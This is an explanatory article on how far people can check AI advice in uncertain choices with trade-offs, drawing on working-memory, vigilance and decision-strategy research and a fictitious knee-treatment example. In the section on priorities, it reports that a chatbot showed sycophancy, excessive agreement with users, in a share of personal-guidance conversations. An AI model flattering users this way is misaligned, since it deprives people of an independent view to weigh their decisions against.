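# Limits on human scrutiny of AI advice in uncertain choices with trade-offs

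## What checking AI advice involves

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, have become a common source of advice on personal and professional decisions. A person describes a problem, and the system lists options, estimates what each would lead to, recommends one and gives reasons. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) use "AI-assisted decision-making" to mean that an AI supplies predictions or explanations and a human makes the final choice. They note that if the AI is more accurate than the human, the human could do well by always following it, and it is unclear why a human should take part, except for legal and ethical reasons.

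Before acting on AI advice, a person can check its facts, its inferences, what it leaves out, and whether its priorities match their own. Checking the priorities matters most when outcomes are uncertain and no option is best on every count. People bring many such decisions to chatbots. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated classifier on roughly 639,000 conversations and found that in about 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 27% were about health and wellness and 26% were about careers. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports on a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. Those who use chatbots for health have reasons that include diagnosing themselves and learning more about treatments, and nearly all of them find the information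 helpful.

### Five steps, worked through on one decision

A patient with a worn knee might ask a chatbot what to do. If the chatbot compares four treatments on six attributes, she has 24 entries to look at. The figures below are fictitious.

| | Surgery | Injections | Tablets | Supervised exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of marked relief after one year | 80% | 55% | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of a serious complication | 4% | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
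| Weeks away from work | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost to the patient (dollars) | 3,000 | 900 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Chance of needing more treatment within five years | 10% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Hours of effort a week | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The chatbot recommends surgery because it offers the best chance of relief and the lowest chance of needing more treatment later. Both reasons match the table, but surgery also has the highest complication rate, the highest cost and the longest time off work.

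The patient first has to understand the claim. "80%" could mean that 80 patients in 100 report marked relief after a year, or that the average patient's pain falls by 80%. A patient who misunderstands the figure will misjudge whatever depends on it.

Then she can check the facts. Each entry comes from a trial, a price list or a guess, and the trial may have enrolled people twenty years younger than she is. Tracing all 24 entries takes two hours at five minutes each, and a medical statistic will probably take longer. Checking cost is the time and mental effort needed to find out whether advice is sound.

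A bad argument can rest on true entries, so the reasoning needs a separate check. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, commonly produce text that is fluent and factually accurate but has gaps in its logic. Suppose the chatbot writes that by declining surgery the patient would give up an 80% chance of relief. Supervised exercise brings relief to 60% of patients, so she would give up only 20 percentage points. To catch the error, she has to compare the chatbot's sentence with both entries.

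The fourth step is to look for what is missing. The table lists the four treatments as alternatives, but she could try exercise for six months and have the operation only if the knee is no better. All 24 entries are correct, and she could check every one without coming across this fifth option. She has to supply it from her own knowledge or another source. The table may also lack a whole row, such as one on whether an operation now would make a later one harder.

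Finally, she has to compare the AI's priorities with her own. Any recommendation in a choice like this gives some attributes more weight than others, whether or not it says so, and this one puts relief above time at work. The patient may be self-employed and willing to accept a chance of relief more than 20 percentage points lower to avoid eight weeks without income. Exercise would then be better for her than surgery on those two attributes, even though every entry is correct. The AI also needs to have a view distinct from hers, because a chatbot that repeats her first inclination gives her nothing to compare it with. Anthropic's automated grader found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships.

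The first four steps are analysis, the part of scrutiny that concerns facts, probabilities and inferences. The last is reflection, which concerns one's own aims and how much each should count. Expected utility theory, the standard formal account of choice under uncertainty, keeps the two apart in its notation. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out, the value of an option P is

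V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

To calculate an option's expected utility, one multiplies the probability pᵢ of each possible consequence xᵢ by its utility u(xᵢ), a measure of how much the person wants it, and adds up the products. Analysis covers the list of options, the consequences, the probabilities and the addition, while u is a matter for reflection. The patient's utilities can't be looked up in a trial or price list, and she may not have a complete set herself. The theory assumes that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, but the encyclopedia entry treats this assumption more as a mathematical convenience than as a principle of rationality. The patient may not know how many weeks of work a painless knee is worth to her before she has to choose, or perhaps even when she does.

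### The limits of the person who checks

Nobody takes all five steps with every piece of advice. In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the term bounded rationality for choice by agents with the limited information and computing power that real organisms have. He wanted such agents to replace the one in standard economic theory, which has complete information, perfect foresight and the means to solve any optimization problem.

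The statistician Leonard Savage saw the same difficulty in the standard theory. A person who bets on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply with the theory, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, but suspected that this would lead to paradox.

His example counts against treating full scrutiny as a duty. The Stanford entry distinguishes a normative standard, used to evaluate a decision, from prescriptive advice, which has to suit the abilities of the person who receives it. The five steps are a normative standard and would often be bad advice. For example, the patient should not spend two hours tracing entries if one call to her doctor would settle the doubtful ones. The five steps can still serve as a standard, because the table has only 24 entries and a person can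 check some of them. Checking all of one's beliefs is a much larger task. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes epistemologists who reason that, since no human can check all of his or her beliefs for consistency, complete consistency is not an appropriate standard at all.

Attention and working memory most limit how much the patient can check. Attention selects some information for processing at the expense of the rest, so while she studies complications she is not weighing costs. Working memory, which holds and manipulates information during thinking, has room for only a handful of items. A written table means she doesn't have to hold all the information in her head, but she still has to compare it.

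Psychologists often describe the resulting behavior in terms of fast and slow thinking. *Dual Process Theory of Thought and Default Mode Network* summarizes fast thinking as quick, effortless and associative, and slow thinking as effortful and based on abstract rules. The patient would be thinking fast when she feels that the advice sounds right, and slowly when she works out the 20 points.

Researchers dispute how literally to take this picture. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, criticizes the assumption that intuition and deliberation each produce responses the other cannot, as well as the usual accounts of how people switch between them. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, reply that research on how people work out what others think provides abundant evidence for such separate responses. More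 recent data point toward De Neys's view. In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, people with low and high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, seemed to differ in degree, not in kind, when they reasoned about probabilities. The researchers call this support preliminary. "Reflection" in the test's name means reconsidering an answer, not thinking about one's aims. Sherman and Klein (2023), in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, hold that the approach is useful but does not describe behavior accurately. It seems safest to use "fast" and "slow" for how much effort a person spends, without assuming two separate systems.

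### Advice with a right answer and advice without one

Most experiments on AI advice measure overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice. Its opposite, underreliance, is rejecting right advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid and neglect other evidence. It can lead the patient to follow a bad recommendation or to miss something the chatbot fails to mention, such as the plan to try exercise first.

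In some early experiments, participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred human judgment, even though the algorithm did better on average. Researchers named this algorithm aversion. Steyvers and Kumar point out that those participants decided only once whether to delegate and never learned the outcome. In later experiments with many rounds, people based how much they relied on the AI on their own confidence, the AI's expressed confidence and its overall performance. In one of these experiments, they came close to the best possible strategy.

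Reliance on AI advice is easy to score when each question has a right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. In 20 of them, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight cases. A participant who starts right, receives wrong advice and ends wrong has overrelied. However, the traditional scoring also counts it as overreliance when a participant starts wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, though the advice may have changed nothing. A newer scheme counts only cases in which either the participant's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both.

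The patient's choice fits none of the eight cases. A researcher could score the claim that surgery brings marked relief to 80% of patients. But nobody can score the advice "have the surgery" without knowing what relief and eight weeks of work are worth to her, and another patient with the same knee might rightly choose differently. Ibrahim and colleagues recognize this difficulty for life choices and ethical judgments, and propose to look at outcomes, perhaps weeks later. A person who relied on the AI and did not get the result they wanted would count as having overrelied. This looks wrong for uncertain choices. The patient could check everything, accept the recommendation because it fits her priorities, and still be among the 20 in 100 who get no marked relief. The measure would record overreliance, although she only had bad luck. Averaging over many patients would remove the luck, but researchers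 would still need to know what each patient wanted. The term "overreliance" is useful only where a choice has a right answer.

A person can leave part of a task to the AI and still scrutinize its advice. Cognitive offloading means handing a defined part of a task to a tool while still directing the reasoning, as when the patient has the chatbot convert each cost into monthly payments. The researchers Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for adopting the AI's verdict with minimal scrutiny. An observer cannot always tell the two apart. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which a Stanford laboratory analyzed roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. People set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them and usually adapted what Claude produced, but they varied in how much of it they understood.

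### Why people check so little

If the patient accepts the recommendation after twenty seconds, she may have been unable to check it further because comparing the options overloads her working memory, she lacks the medical knowledge, or the appointment is in an hour. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise suggest that people whose task exceeds their mental capacity may fall back on the model's output without verifying it.

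She may instead have been able to check the advice but unwilling, because she judged the likely gain too small to justify the effort. Raees and Papangelis cite work in which people overrelied on AI less when a right answer was worth more to them. For example, they overrelied less when a right answer would keep them from sending an unprofessional email to a boss than when they were judging the sentiment of a tweet.

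Alternatively, the patient may not have noticed that the advice needed checking. Errors don't stand out in fluent, confident text, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users mistake polish for reliability. In that case, she never considers whether checking is worthwhile. Similarly, if the chatbot does not state how much weight it gave each priority, she may not realize that it weighted them at all.

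The twenty seconds look the same whether a person was unable to check, unwilling to check or did not notice a problem, but different changes would affect the behavior in each case. Higher stakes should move a person who was unwilling and do little for one who was unable. A shorter table or more time should help the person who was unable, and a warning beside the doubtful entry should help the person who had not noticed. These tests are imperfect, since a warning also reduces the effort of checking and so might move an unwilling person as well. More than one explanation can also apply to the same decision. The same patient may be unwilling to trace 24 entries, unable to judge whether a trial's participants resemble her, and unaware of the missing option.

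### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory measurements of attention and memory are evidence about inability because they can show what people fail to do even when they try, though usually with simpler material than medical advice. Research on how people choose between conflicting options is relevant to reflection because it can show whether people have stable priorities to compare with an AI's. Researchers can use formal models to derive how much checking is worthwhile under stated assumptions, but the models can't show whether anyone meets those assumptions.

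Experimenters can measure overreliance directly by planting errors in the AI's advice and counting how often people accept them. This method requires a right answer, so it offers little evidence about reflection. The choice of participants is another weakness. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and 7 simulated the AI. Experiments with clinicians and other professionals partly address this weakness. Trials of remedies, such as designs that make people think before they can accept the advice, show whether checking can improve. Which remedies work also provides some evidence about which explanation is correct.

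Workplace records and surveys come closest to real decisions with real stakes, but they lack a comparison group. Surveys also depend on what people notice about their own checking. Transcripts avoid that problem but don't show what happens after the conversation ends. Anthropic's researchers could count how many people asked Claude what to do, but they could not tell whether Claude changed anyone's mind or how people acted afterward.

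## Laboratory measurements of attention, memory and understanding

Psychologists were measuring how much people can hold in mind long before chatbots could give advice. In the simplest test of working memory, an experimenter reads out a list of digits or words and the participant immediately repeats it. The lists get longer until the participant fails.

### Working memory

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller pointed out that people could repeat about seven items and could sort single stimuli, such as tones, into only about six or seven categories. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, he cautiously asked whether the match was more than a coincidence. "Seven, plus or minus two" still became the textbook figure.

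Memory treats a familiar group of items as a single unit, called a chunk. Someone who recognizes the years 1945 and 1969 in the digits 1-9-4-5-1-9-6-9 can remember two chunks instead of eight separate digits. People can also remember more items by silently repeating them. In 2001, the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that minimized both grouping and repetition, and he put the limit at about four chunks. His later article, *The Magical Mystery Four*, gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan prevented silent repetition. Participants recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or well-learned pairs of words.

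Some researchers doubt that a single capacity limit applies to all material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* lists memory spans of around eight for digits, close to six for concrete words, four to five for colors and one to two for shaded cubes. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* discusses experiments in which recall tended to fall as lists got longer even when the number of chunks stayed the same, perhaps because some of the larger chunks broke apart.

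When people read AI advice, their working memory probably holds closer to three or four chunks than seven. A patient reading unfamiliar medical claims has few patterns to group them by, and she can't rehearse one claim while reading the next. The sentence "surgery brings marked relief within a year to 80% of patients under 70" contains a treatment, an outcome, a period, a number and a group of people. A surgeon may hold all of this as one chunk, but it may fill the patient's working memory.

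### Relating several variables at once

To check an argument, a person also has to relate the items to each other. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and his colleagues measured how many variables people can relate at once. They gave participants bar graphs of fictitious data on everyday topics and asked them to complete a partial description to match each graph. The graphs showed statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

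Suppose that exercise relieves pain better than tablets do, and that its advantage is larger for people under 60. This is a two-way interaction between treatment and age. If age makes more difference to that advantage in people whose pain began recently, the interaction is three-way. If that pattern is stronger in women than in men, it is four-way. Nobody can interpret the four-way interaction by dealing with age first and sex later, because the effect of each variable depends on the others.

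Halford's team tried to vary only the complexity of the problems. For instance, they compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that used the same number of bars and about as many words. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones. On five-way interactions, they did no better than chance.

The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students with experience of this type of data, so the general public would probably do worse. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford recalled participants making comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" about the four-way problems. Confidence fell along with performance, which suggests that people notice when they can no longer follow a problem. However, Halford warned that a worker with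 too many variables to consider may switch to a simpler version of the task and make the wrong decision as a result. A patient who did this with AI advice would still reach a verdict and might believe she had checked the whole argument.

One experiment with 30 people is weak evidence for a universal limit, but it is consistent with other research. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* reports that most two-year-olds can relate two variables, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four in a single decision.

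The limit applies only when a person has to consider all the variables together. Comparing four treatments on six attributes takes a while but mostly doesn't require this, because the patient can compare complication rates, write down the result and move on to cost. The limit matters when the advice contains conditions that depend on each other. If a chatbot writes that surgery is better for people under 60, unless they are self-employed, in which case it depends on their savings and on how long the pain has lasted, the patient's task is closer to Halford's hardest problems.

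### Reading time and the speed of thought

Long advice also takes time to read. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. Most adults read it at about 175 to 300 words a minute.

A chatbot's 3,000-word rationale for a recommendation takes about 12.6 minutes to read once at 238 words a minute, or about 17 minutes at 175. If the rationale contains 40 factual claims and each takes five minutes to trace, checking them adds three hours and twenty minutes.

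Readers also forget as they read. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, information stays in short-term memory for about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses it. At 238 words a minute, a person reads 60 to 80 words in that time. If a claim near the beginning contradicts one 2,000 words later, readers reach the second more than eight minutes after the first, and they will notice the contradiction only if the first claim reached their long-term memory or they go back to it. Readers remember the gist of what they read, so they should notice a reversal of the main conclusion more easily than a change from 80% to 60%.

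In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) propose a more general limit. They estimate that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They count the different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. For example, an advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit because English text is so predictable, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second.

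They collected similar figures for many other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Choosing a response to a signal in the laboratory | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorizing the order of a shuffled deck (record holder) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

The highest figures are about ten times the lowest. That spread is small compared with the gap between 10 and a billion bits per second, but large for estimating how fast a person can check advice. The figures also depend on how researchers count. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) puts conversational English at about 13 bits per second, compared with an earlier estimate of 39, because listeners can use context to predict much of what comes next. If each word has five characters and each character carries one bit, as Zheng and Meister assume, reading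 238 words a minute comes to about 20 bits per second. That is below the range they give for reading and twice their headline figure of 10.

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarizes their argument that movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Checking advice is deliberate, so this objection does little to help someone who is doing it. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight". *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) cautions that existing estimates may not hold for every way of presenting information, because they come from people who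 work through a natural body and a fixed task interface.

*The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* gives a still lower figure, 3 to 4 bits per second, for the mental control people need to decide between conflicting signals. None of these rates can be converted into claims checked per minute. Zheng and Meister's observation that deliberate thought goes one step at a time is more useful here. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although evaluating them in parallel would be a huge advantage. A person comparing four treatments probably has to do the same.

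### Watching for rare errors

A person with enough time and memory may still miss an error because her attention lapses. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected fewer signals the longer they watched. He reproduced the decline in the laboratory, and psychologists now call it the vigilance decrement. In one version of the test, participants watch a pointer that moves around a dial in steps and report the occasional double step. The decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

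Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace a long dispute over the cause of the decrement. Much of the dispute uses signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a target. The observer may have become worse at telling targets from everything else (lower sensitivity), or may want more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to the criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to sensitivity. Jerison and Pickett suggested the same year that observers stop looking at the display part of the time. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still describe the cause as a central question.

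The dispute matters here because these causes resemble different explanations of shallow checking. Lower sensitivity would be a kind of inability, while a stricter criterion may be closer to unwillingness. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that motivation and effort drive much of the shift in criterion. A person who has stopped looking doesn't notice that anything needs attention. Norman Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging participants to pay attention had no effect. The failure of urging is some evidence that unwillingness isn't the full explanation, although urging is a weak incentive.

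People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets that searchers missed rose from 7% to 30% (*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). This low-prevalence effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect mainly to a shift in the criterion rather than to worse perception. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they say that one is present. In a leading account, searchers also have a threshold for how long they look before they give up.

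A good AI makes few errors, so a person checking its advice may miss a larger share of them. Suppose she checks 1,000 claims and the laboratory rates apply. If half the claims are wrong, she misses 7% of 500 errors, which is 35. If only 1% are wrong, she misses 30% of 10 errors, which is 3. She misses far fewer errors with the more accurate AI, but each one is about four times as likely to get past her, so her checking protects her less than she might expect from her success with the worse AI.

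These rates may well not apply to text, because readers don't know in advance what form an error will take, whereas people searching X-rays know what a weapon looks like. Caruso and colleagues also describe several experiments, including searches for road hazards and abnormal blood cells, in which participants adopted the stricter criterion only when they learned after each answer whether they had been right. People who take advice from a chatbot often never learn whether it was right, so rarity may affect them less than it affects laboratory participants. But they also lack the feedback that helped Mackworth's observers stay alert.

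In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paying people more to find rare targets improved detection of those targets, but rarity influenced search more than reward did. Wolfe and colleagues also tried seven ways to reduce misses, including making people search in pairs and slowing down their responses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only method that increased detection was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and participants received feedback, and that this also increased false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches with 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 participants and, as their title indicates, attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, a higher reward would help mainly by keeping people's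 minds on the task.

The vigilance decrement probably matters little for a patient who reads one recommendation for twelve minutes, and more for someone who spends an afternoon approving an AI's actions one after another. The low-prevalence effect could matter for both.

### Ego depletion and decision fatigue

Researchers have reproduced the vigilance decrement and the low-prevalence effect many times, but a more famous claim about mental tiredness has replicated much less well. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had to eat radishes and resist chocolates gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles. They proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource and called the loss of this resource ego depletion. A 2016 study by 23 laboratories, which used a common procedure and more than 2,000 participants, found an average effect close to zero. A second project, published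 by 36 laboratories in 2021, also found an effect close to zero in about 3,500 participants.

"Decision fatigue" applies a similar idea to making many choices in a row. The best-known evidence for it is a 2011 analysis of Israeli parole hearings, in which the share of favorable rulings fell from about 65% to almost zero over a session and recovered after a food break. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often, tended to come at the end of a session.

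None of this evidence rules out that tired people check less, but it would be unwise to explain shallow checking by saying that a person has used up her willpower or her supply of decisions. The vigilance decrement is a better reason to expect people to check worse after a long session, because the decline is well established, although its cause is uncertain.

### The feeling of understanding

People decide how much to check partly by how well they think they understand. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how accurate this sense of understanding is. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and many discovered only when they tried to explain a device that they didn't know how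 its parts worked together. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

The illusion is more specific than general overconfidence. When participants rated how well they knew procedures or film plots and then had to describe them, their ratings hardly fell. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people can often see a device's parts while they use it, and believe they already know what they could work out by looking at those parts.

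Something similar could happen with an AI's rationale. Each sentence makes sense as the patient reads it, and the whole rationale stays on the screen, so she may assume that she can judge the argument because she can follow it. She could test this by closing the window and explaining why surgery is better than exercise for someone in her position. Failing would show her that she needs to look again, but without such a test she has no reason to. The illusion therefore supports the explanation that people don't notice the need to check.

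The illusion extends beyond devices to some subjects on which people hold opinions, such as public policy. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people rated their understanding of policies lower after trying to explain how the policies work. The participants' views also became more moderate. In later replications, Crawford and Ruscio found the same fall in rated understanding but not the change in views. Trying to explain a policy may therefore show people that they understand it less well than they thought without changing whether they favor it.

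### Expertise, chunking and written notes

The main reply is that people routinely get around these limits by learning patterns, writing things down and working through hard problems in stages. In a classic 1973 study of chess, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters did far better than beginners when the position came from a real game, because they saw familiar groups of pieces where beginners saw single pieces. The masters lost most of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random.

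The reply is correct for familiar arguments. An orthopedic surgeon who reads the advice about the knee will recognize the usual argument for an operation and can concentrate on whatever is unusual about this patient. The result with random positions suggests that her expertise helps less when an AI combines considerations in a way she has never seen. She then has fewer patterns to draw on and has to go through the argument piece by piece, more like a beginner. Halford's participants were in a similar situation. They knew how to read such graphs, but each problem was new, and they still failed with five variables. Expertise also carries a risk, because a surgeon who recognizes a familiar argument may not check its premises and could miss one that the AI has changed.

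Written notes help more generally, though they help people store information more than relate it. Halford's participants had the graphs in front of them, so forgetting the data can't be the whole reason they failed. With paper and enough time, a person could still work out a five-way interaction by calculating one difference, writing it down and using it in the next calculation. This breaks a problem that nobody can grasp at once into easy steps, but there are many of them, since five variables with two values each make 32 combinations. Time is therefore often the limit for a patient with a pen, and she may reasonably decide that the answer isn't worth an hour of arithmetic.

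Notes also can't supply knowledge that the person lacks. A patient can write down every claim in a 3,000-word rationale and still be unable to judge whether a trial's participants were enough like her for the results to apply. Expertise, chunking and notes seem to extend scrutiny a great deal when the AI reasons in familiar ways or the argument separates into steps, but much less when the argument is unfamiliar and its parts all depend on each other.

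### Tasks without AI

In all these experiments, the experimenters tell participants what to do, but the patient has to think of checking the chatbot's advice herself and decide how far to go. The laboratory limits are therefore closer to an upper limit on how much she will check than a prediction of it, since she might be able to hold four chunks of information in mind but use only one.

The tasks also have right answers, so the results apply to analysis but not to reflection. Zheng and Meister leave out activities such as dancing and dreaming, for which a rate would be hard to define.

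Finally, the laboratory tasks used materials such as lists of digits and bar graphs, which contain no arguments and don't let participants ask questions. A chatbot gives reasons, which may persuade the patient to stop checking before she reaches any limit of attention, memory or understanding. It can also make checking easier, because if she loses track of a four-way interaction, she can ask for it in smaller steps, which Halford's participants could not do. But the chatbot would write those steps too, so they could repeat an error from the original argument.

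## Studies of choice between options that conflict

The patient choosing among four treatments has to remember and relate facts, and she also has to give up some of one thing to get more of another, because no treatment is best on every count. Psychologists have studied such choices for decades, partly by recording what people look at before they decide.

### Recording what people look at

A final choice reveals little about how a person reached it. Two patients may both pick surgery, one after weighing all six attributes and the other after glancing at the relief figures. Process-tracing studies tell such people apart by hiding the information and recording which pieces they uncover. In 1976, for example, the psychologist John Payne had people choose between apartments whose details were on covered cards. They tended to compare everything when there were two apartments, but when there were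 six or twelve, they ruled out most of them after looking at a few details and examined only the rest closely.

Researchers later used computers to do the recording. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, used a program called Mouselab, which shows a grid of closed boxes. A box opens when the participant moves the cursor into it and closes when the cursor leaves, and the program logs the order and timing. The order matters because different ways of choosing need different paths through the grid. Someone who weighs everything reads all about surgery, then all about injections, while someone who uses a shortcut is more likely to read the complication rates of all four treatments and perhaps stop there. Payne and his colleagues summarized each path as a number between +1 (every move stays within an option) and −1 (every move stays within an attribute).

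Their 16 undergraduate participants each made 40 choices among four gambles, each with four possible outcomes, and could win up to $9.99. Half of the choices had a 15-second limit. Under this limit, the students opened about 17 boxes instead of 35, spent less time on each, and gave a slightly larger share of their time to the most likely outcome. The path score moved from −0.22 to −0.28, toward shortcuts, but this shift just missed statistical significance. Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage later found a similar shift under time pressure in a different task.

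A larger shift came from varying how much the probabilities differed, which made no way of choosing harder. In half of the problems, the four probabilities differed greatly, so one outcome was often much more likely than the rest. The path score was −0.37 in these problems and −0.12 in the others. Looking only at the most likely outcome takes the same amount of work in both kinds of problem, but it reduces accuracy less when the other outcomes rarely happen. The students seem to have taken this shortcut where it reduced accuracy little, not just where thinking was difficult. This supports the explanation that people check less when they judge that further checking isn't worth the effort.

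Payne, Bettman and Johnson's *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993) developed this balance between effort and accuracy into a general account of how people choose decision strategies. The account doesn't imply that people always balance the two well. In the experiments described in *When time is money*, where delay had a cost, participants whose goal was to choose accurately had lower expected payoffs than those whose goal was to save effort.

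### Counting the steps

*Cognitive Effort and Decision Making Strategies* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1986) measures effort by breaking each way of choosing into elementary operations, such as reading a number or adding two numbers. With full weighting, the patient takes one treatment at a time. For each attribute, she reads how much it matters to her and how well the treatment does on it, then multiplies the two. She adds up the six products, compares the total with the best so far and keeps the higher one.

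If she chooses by the most important attribute alone, she reads the six weights, finds the largest with five comparisons, reads the four treatments' values on that attribute, and finds the best with three more comparisons. A middle course is to ignore the weights and treat every attribute as equally important.

| Operation | Full weighting | Equal weights | Most important attribute only |
|---|---|---|---|
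| Reading a weight | 24 | 0 | 6 |
| Reading a value | 24 | 24 | 4 |
| Multiplying | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Comparing | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 95 | 47 | 18 |

Bettman and his colleagues also count discarding an option or attribute as an operation, which would add a few steps to the last column.

They tested the method on seven adults, who learned six ways of choosing between job candidates and made 20 decisions with each. The program opened a box only if the prescribed method required that box next. A model that gave each type of operation its own duration explained 81% of the variation in decision times. Reading a number took 1.19 seconds, an addition 0.84 and a multiplication 2.23. At those speeds, full weighting would take the patient just over two minutes and the shortcut about 13 seconds.

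The two-minute figure is an extrapolation, because none of the problems had more than four attributes. People in pilot tests had found more than four extremely difficult, especially with full weighting. Even on the smaller problems, participants picked the wrong candidate 11% of the time. Their errors also varied with problem size in a way that the count of operations did not capture. The researchers suspect that people lose track of things such as which option is currently the best.

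The arithmetic would take the patient two minutes, compared with two hours to trace 24 entries to their sources, so the arithmetic alone probably isn't what stops her. The experiment gave participants a score from 2 to 7 for each job candidate on each quality, and a weight for each quality. It left out the harder work that the patient faces. She must first put percentages, weeks and dollars on a common scale, and nobody has told her how much each should count. A chatbot could carry out all 95 operations at once, but it needs six weights and has to assume any that she doesn't supply.

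### How shortcuts go wrong

Payne's group estimated what shortcuts cost by simulating ten ways of choosing on thousands of random problems. They scored each method on a scale from random choice to the best available option:

relative accuracy = (value of chosen option − value of random choice) / (value of best option − value of random choice)

An option's value here is the weighted sum of its attributes, so choosing by full weighting scores 1 by definition. When some attributes mattered much more than others, choosing by the most important attribute alone scored 0.90 with about 40% of the operations that full weighting required. When the weights were similar, treating them as equal scored 0.89 with about half the operations. This second result applies to lists that could include dominated options, meaning options that another option matches or beats on every attribute.

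Some shortcuts did much worse once the dominated options were removed, such as taking the first option that is acceptable on every attribute or the option that wins the most attribute-by-attribute comparisons. A competent AI will normally leave out treatments that are worse in every respect, and the knee table contains none. This makes the AI's list more useful, but it leaves the patient with only the choices that involve trade-offs, where these shortcuts work poorly.

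Tight limits reversed the ranking of the methods. With only 50 operations allowed, the relative accuracy of full weighting fell to 0.2 in one type of problem. Elimination by aspects, which drops every option that falls short on the most important attribute, then on the next, and so on, fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. When time is short, checking every option roughly is usually better than checking half of them carefully. In the knee table, 50 operations of full weighting would give the patient totals for surgery and injections but tell her almost nothing about tablets or exercise, so she would choose the better of the two treatments the chatbot listed first.

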